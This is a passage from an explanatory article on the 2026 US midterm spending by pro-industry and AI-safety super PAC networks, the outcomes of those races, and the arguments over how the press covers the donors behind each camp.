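Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but some of the pro-industry groups' losses would have happened whatever voters thought of AI, because it was a good year for Democrats. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either AI camp backed in close races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Pro-industry groups had put $18.5 million into helping Republicans and $11 million into helping Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

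White's figures also need some care because they combine crypto and AI. By the morning after the election, the side those industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known result, and the industries had spent $74.7 million on those losses. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million of that trying to stop Sherrod Brown, who won the race for Ohio's other Senate seat.

### How AI differs from crypto

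Piper argued in June, the day before Bores lost, that Fairshake's approach succeeded because most voters paid no attention to crypto, so a politician could give the industry what it wanted at little political risk. Piper wrote that Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI, so legislators had to weigh the donors' anger against the voters'.

Polls support part of this. More than three-quarters of Americans told CNN in September that they had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and seven in ten opposed building data centers, Rouhandeh reported. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that this anger had helped the Democrats win.

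But people can dislike AI without voting on it. Rogelberg reported in June that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, had found AI rising in importance faster than any other issue but still ranking only 29th of 39. Much of the anger is also about data centers, and someone who doesn't want one nearby may have no opinion on safety reports from AI developers.

Brown's victory counts against Piper's explanation. Ohio's voters had presumably not become passionate about crypto, yet Fairshake's largest campaign failed there. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races, and all three losing candidates were Republicans. It did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto groups spent went to winners. Big spending seems to have worked best in contests within a party, where a national swing against Republicans couldn't defeat the candidate.

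The other difference from crypto is that AI money faces organized opposition. No one spent tens of millions of dollars to defend Porter. By late June 2026, super PACs on the safety side had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from groups like Leading the Future, according to the Transformer figures Rogelberg used. The Bores race accounts for much of that lead. Still, a politician who took on the AI industry could now hope for more help than crypto's critics ever had.

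### Does the threat still work?

In October even OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was right if the aim was to keep supporters of regulation out of Congress, but the aim may have been wider. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that it will target those who promote regulation without the industry's input, and Public First promises to support those who do.

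It is hard to establish whether those signals changed anyone's behavior, because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear has little reason to admit it. Schleifer reported in May that candidates were ducking for cover, which is some evidence of fear, though they may have feared getting caught between the two networks. There is also evidence of defiance. Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, made the industry's money an issue in his campaign for Utah's state senate and won. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress.

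White thinks that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake, and the same probably goes for Leading the Future, which never had a victory like Fairshake's over Brown in 2024. But Brown spent nearly two years out of the Senate and had to overcome $64 million in spending against him to return. That could still persuade a legislator with no strong views on AI to work on something else.

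## What do the two camps say about press coverage of their money?

Hardly anyone in either camp has publicly criticized Schleifer by name. Their complaints are mostly about the press in general. The industry's allies think reporters overlook the fortunes behind AI safety groups, while the safety side dislikes coverage that treats the two sides as equals.

### Criticism of Schleifer himself

The available comments on Schleifer's coverage are mild. When he introduced himself on the effective altruists' forum in 2022 as "EA-sympathetic", one reader warned that "anything you write to Teddy could end up in an article" and worried that the post made him sound closer to the movement than he was. Another reader called his interview with Sam Bankman-Fried "quite fair" and thought Bankman-Fried came across in a neutral-to-positive light. FTX collapsed later that year, and a harsher critic could now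 say that the interview was too kind.

Schleifer has said that many tech billionaires are "very thin-skinned" about his questions. He thinks the questions seem strange to them more than unfair, because they aren't used to serious journalism about philanthropy and think of their giving as "almost above criticism". In his view, they feel threatened when someone asks how their charity is structured or how much it has actually given. This is only his account, and the donors might give a different reason for objecting.

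The angriest reaction came from technology investors in November 2025, after the Times reported on conflicts between David Sacks's business interests and his White House job. Schleifer was apparently one of several reporters on the story. A lawyer for Sacks called it a "hit piece", according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*, and Sacks wrote that whenever his side disproved one accusation, the paper moved on to the next. Gizmodo (2025) collected other reactions, including that of Dan Primack of Axios, who called the story a "nothingburger". The criticism was aimed at the newspaper rather than any one reporter, and concerned coverage of Sacks's investments, not campaign money.

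The donors have mostly responded to coverage of their campaign money by disputing particular facts or saying nothing. After the Times reported on the plans for Public First, Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck* listed Dustin Moskovitz among those who seemed to be involved. A representative told Gizmodo that neither Moskovitz nor his philanthropic organizations were funding Public First. The denial makes it less likely that he is one of the nonprofit's hidden donors, but it covers only the network's launch.

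On June 1, 2026, a few days after Schleifer called the networks' fight a proxy war, OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from Leading the Future. Pixel Envy treated it as a response to his story. But the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), doesn't mention the Times, and the company may have been answering its own staff. At a tense meeting in May, employees had pressed Chris Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Andreessen Horowitz declined to comment for that article.

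### Do reporters overlook the money behind AI safety?

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, makes the fullest case that news outlets quote warnings of an AI catastrophe without mentioning the movements and donors behind them. Weiss-Blatt chiefly means Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and holds them responsible for hundreds of organizations devoted to existential risk from AI. One of the article's examples is the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict AI rules and received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to say who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

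That is a reasonable request, and it applies equally to people who say that AI needs few rules. Sacks took the research much further when he charged that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned the public against AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), the $1 billion is Weiss-Blatt's estimate of what a few donors had spent on studying or reducing existential risk. It therefore includes research as well as advocacy. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had funded technical safety research at companies such as OpenAI.

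Sacks argued that the money had changed public opinion, citing a poll in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap doesn't show what the donors achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular blog about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the extinction risks that concern the billionaires. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center supports this. It found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons.

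*The $43 Billion Machine*, from the conservative group Bull Moose Project, gives a larger total. It describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic who have given $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion, so about 86 percent of the total has not yet been given. Much of the promised money apparently depends on a pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and they could give that to almost any cause.

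The $5.9 billion isn't all AI money, either. Coefficient Giving accounts for $3.9 billion of it, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes that grantmaker as a major force in global public health and animal welfare. The Bull Moose Project also counts $611 million in political gifts, 99.8 percent of them to Democrats. The donors it counts include longtime Democratic givers Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, and $135 million of the total came from Moskovitz, whose known campaign money went toward defeating Trump. The sums are real, but adding them together makes the campaign for AI regulation look many times richer than it is.

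The New York Post's article on the report also quoted Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI. Pixel Envy pointed out that the Post didn't tell readers who funded Leamer's group, which is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. Weiss-Blatt objects to the same kind of omission, but this one favored the industry.

The complaint mostly doesn't apply to Schleifer. In 2022 he was writing about Bankman-Fried's and Moskovitz's money, and the Times's first account of Public First described some of its backers as "loosely tied to the effective altruism movement". The complaint applies more to his 2026 comparison of the two super PAC networks, because midterm spending totals leave out the philanthropic money that went to AI safety in earlier years. Someone who saw only those totals would underestimate how much organized support the safety side already had.

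### The reporters whom Tarbell pays

The industry also complains about who pays the journalists. In the fall of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC, though not about the facts. The NBC story's author was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms for several months. One of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

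The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made the broader charge that donors were shaping AI coverage by funding the Tarbell fellowship. Tarbell's largest donor was Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had each given between $100,000 and $1 million. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics.

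That review is weaker evidence than it first seems. Its examples include stories about deepfakes, cheating, the energy that data centers use and chatbots that might encourage eating disorders. Many reporters with no connection to Tarbell cover these subjects, and the Examiner didn't compare the fellows with them. The Examiner also found some favorable stories about AI and acknowledged that the fellows' work goes through the same fact-checking as everything else their newsrooms publish.

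Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that "a strict firewall" separated the center's funding from the fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directed coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media said that the newsrooms' editors supervised the fellows. Crosson called it "telling" that OpenAI had attacked the reporting's funding instead of its findings. Coefficient Giving also said it had no part in coverage decisions. In the blog post *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, Adelstein mocked the idea of a conspiracy because the funding was already public.

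A firewall prevents a donor from changing a story, but the donor has still helped decide that newsrooms will have more reporters covering AI. Some readers will also distrust an accurate story once they learn who paid for it, especially if the newsroom discloses the funding only after a complaint. Tani thought the fellows had produced some newsworthy scoops, including critical ones about Anthropic, but said editors "may want to think twice" about the arrangement. Semafor, where Tani works, had briefly hosted a fellow.

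The industry's side has paid more directly for particular messages, whereas a Tarbell fellow can write something the donors dislike. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a Wired report quoted by Pixel Envy. Build American AI later admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X, Transformer reported.

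None of this applies to Schleifer's reporting. Neither Tani nor the Examiner names the Times as a host newsroom, and the paper pays his salary as a staff reporter. The issue does apply to Transformer, the source of much of the public data on AI super PACs, because the Tarbell Center publishes it. Transformer therefore has a financial link to donors on the safety side, which makes its criticism of that side's network more persuasive.

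### Is it fair to treat the two camps as equals?

Transformer noted that Anthropic had set up its own political action committee while OpenAI had none. A reader called this technically correct but misleading, because employees fund Anthropic's committee and can give at most $5,000 each, whereas OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, 10,000 times that limit. The comparison leaves out the $40 million that Anthropic has given to Public First Action. The Brockmans ended up paying only half of their pledge.

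Which side looks bigger depends on what one counts. Andreessen Horowitz has given more than $115.5 million to political committees for the 2026 elections, according to a Times analysis cited in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. But that figure covers committees representing the firm's interests in general, including crypto. Rogelberg found that by late June, safety super PACs had spent more on campaigns than their opponents. Reporters were therefore right to treat the camps as rivals of comparable size in the election itself.

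The safety side also thinks its motives are different. Anthropic says the rules it wants would bring it more scrutiny, and many individual donors say they fear a catastrophe. The Bull Moose Project quotes Sacks's reply that Anthropic is engaged in "sophisticated regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules its competitors will struggle to meet. Adelstein makes the better point that a wealthy person's belief in a risk is no argument against the risk. Nobody can establish from election filings what a donor sincerely believes, so a reporter who works from them should probably report only what the donors ask for.

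Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI. It announced its gifts under its own name, while OpenAI is connected to Leading the Future through people who say they acted privately. That connection may be closer than OpenAI admits. In May 2026, Leamer told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never given money to it or any affiliate, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Leamer's group. Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's money, but he had little reason to invent a corporate funder.

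Public First is the more secretive of the two networks. Transformer found in April that Public First was the only AI group passing money from undisclosed donors through a nonprofit to super PACs. Transformer thought this fit poorly with the group's listing "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Public First wouldn't discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, then its largest named individual donor, said the structure "seems pretty standard". Voters have an interest in knowing about both political donors and dangerous AI models, though the group can fairly answer that hiding one is not the same as hiding the other.

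Axios reported that more named donors came forward in the second quarter, but the network's Republican committee still depended almost entirely on the nonprofit.

Leading the Future isn't fully open either. In April it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported, but the main super PAC's filings showed $75.5 million. Some of the difference may be pledges or gifts to affiliated super PACs, which must name their donors, but some is probably in Build American AI, which doesn't have to. The network has also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to the Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny summarizes, so it discloses more about its donors than about its spending.

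Schleifer's "proxy war" passage is open to part of this criticism, because a reader could easily assume from it that both companies had given money. His later story with Mike Isaac was more precise, since it followed a payment that the Brockmans themselves had promised but never made. Nothing in that story suggests that he favors either side's secrecy.

### What the laws would do

People outside both camps complain instead that stories about donors crowd out the substance. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) expressed frustration that Politico's detailed investigation of Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington concentrated on "who is doing what to whom" and said little about why. The blog's own explanation was that large tech companies wanted to keep small competitors out. White's *Effective obfuscation* (2023) warned against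 the "trap" of presenting the AI debate as effective altruists against accelerationists when there were "far more than two sides".

This objection fits Schleifer's work best. His May 2026 story was about the feud between the networks, and the parts that circulated most widely were about money. Goddard (2026), in *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms*, excerpted two sentences of it for the site Political Wire. They mention a race to shape AI regulation and give the spending totals, but include no rule that either side wants. Goddard chose those sentences, but a reader can still follow the whole feud without learning what a safety plan under New York's law must contain, or whether voters would want one.

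A story about the money can also cover voters' concerns. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) uses the same "proxy war" idea, but it also reports Americans' unease about jobs and energy bills and a bipartisan consensus that Congress should set more rules.

The donors deserve some of the blame for the missing substance, because their advertisements often avoid the subject of AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One of Leading the Future's affiliates promoted a Utah Democrat as having "fought back against MAGA", while another ran the "MAGA warrior" ad for Chris Gober in Texas. Voters who saw either ad would have needed a report on its funding to learn that AI investors had paid for it because of AI.

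Coverage of the donors' money can also draw attention to AI policy. Alex Bores, whom Gizmodo had called obscure early in his campaign, told the Intercept after his defeat that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".
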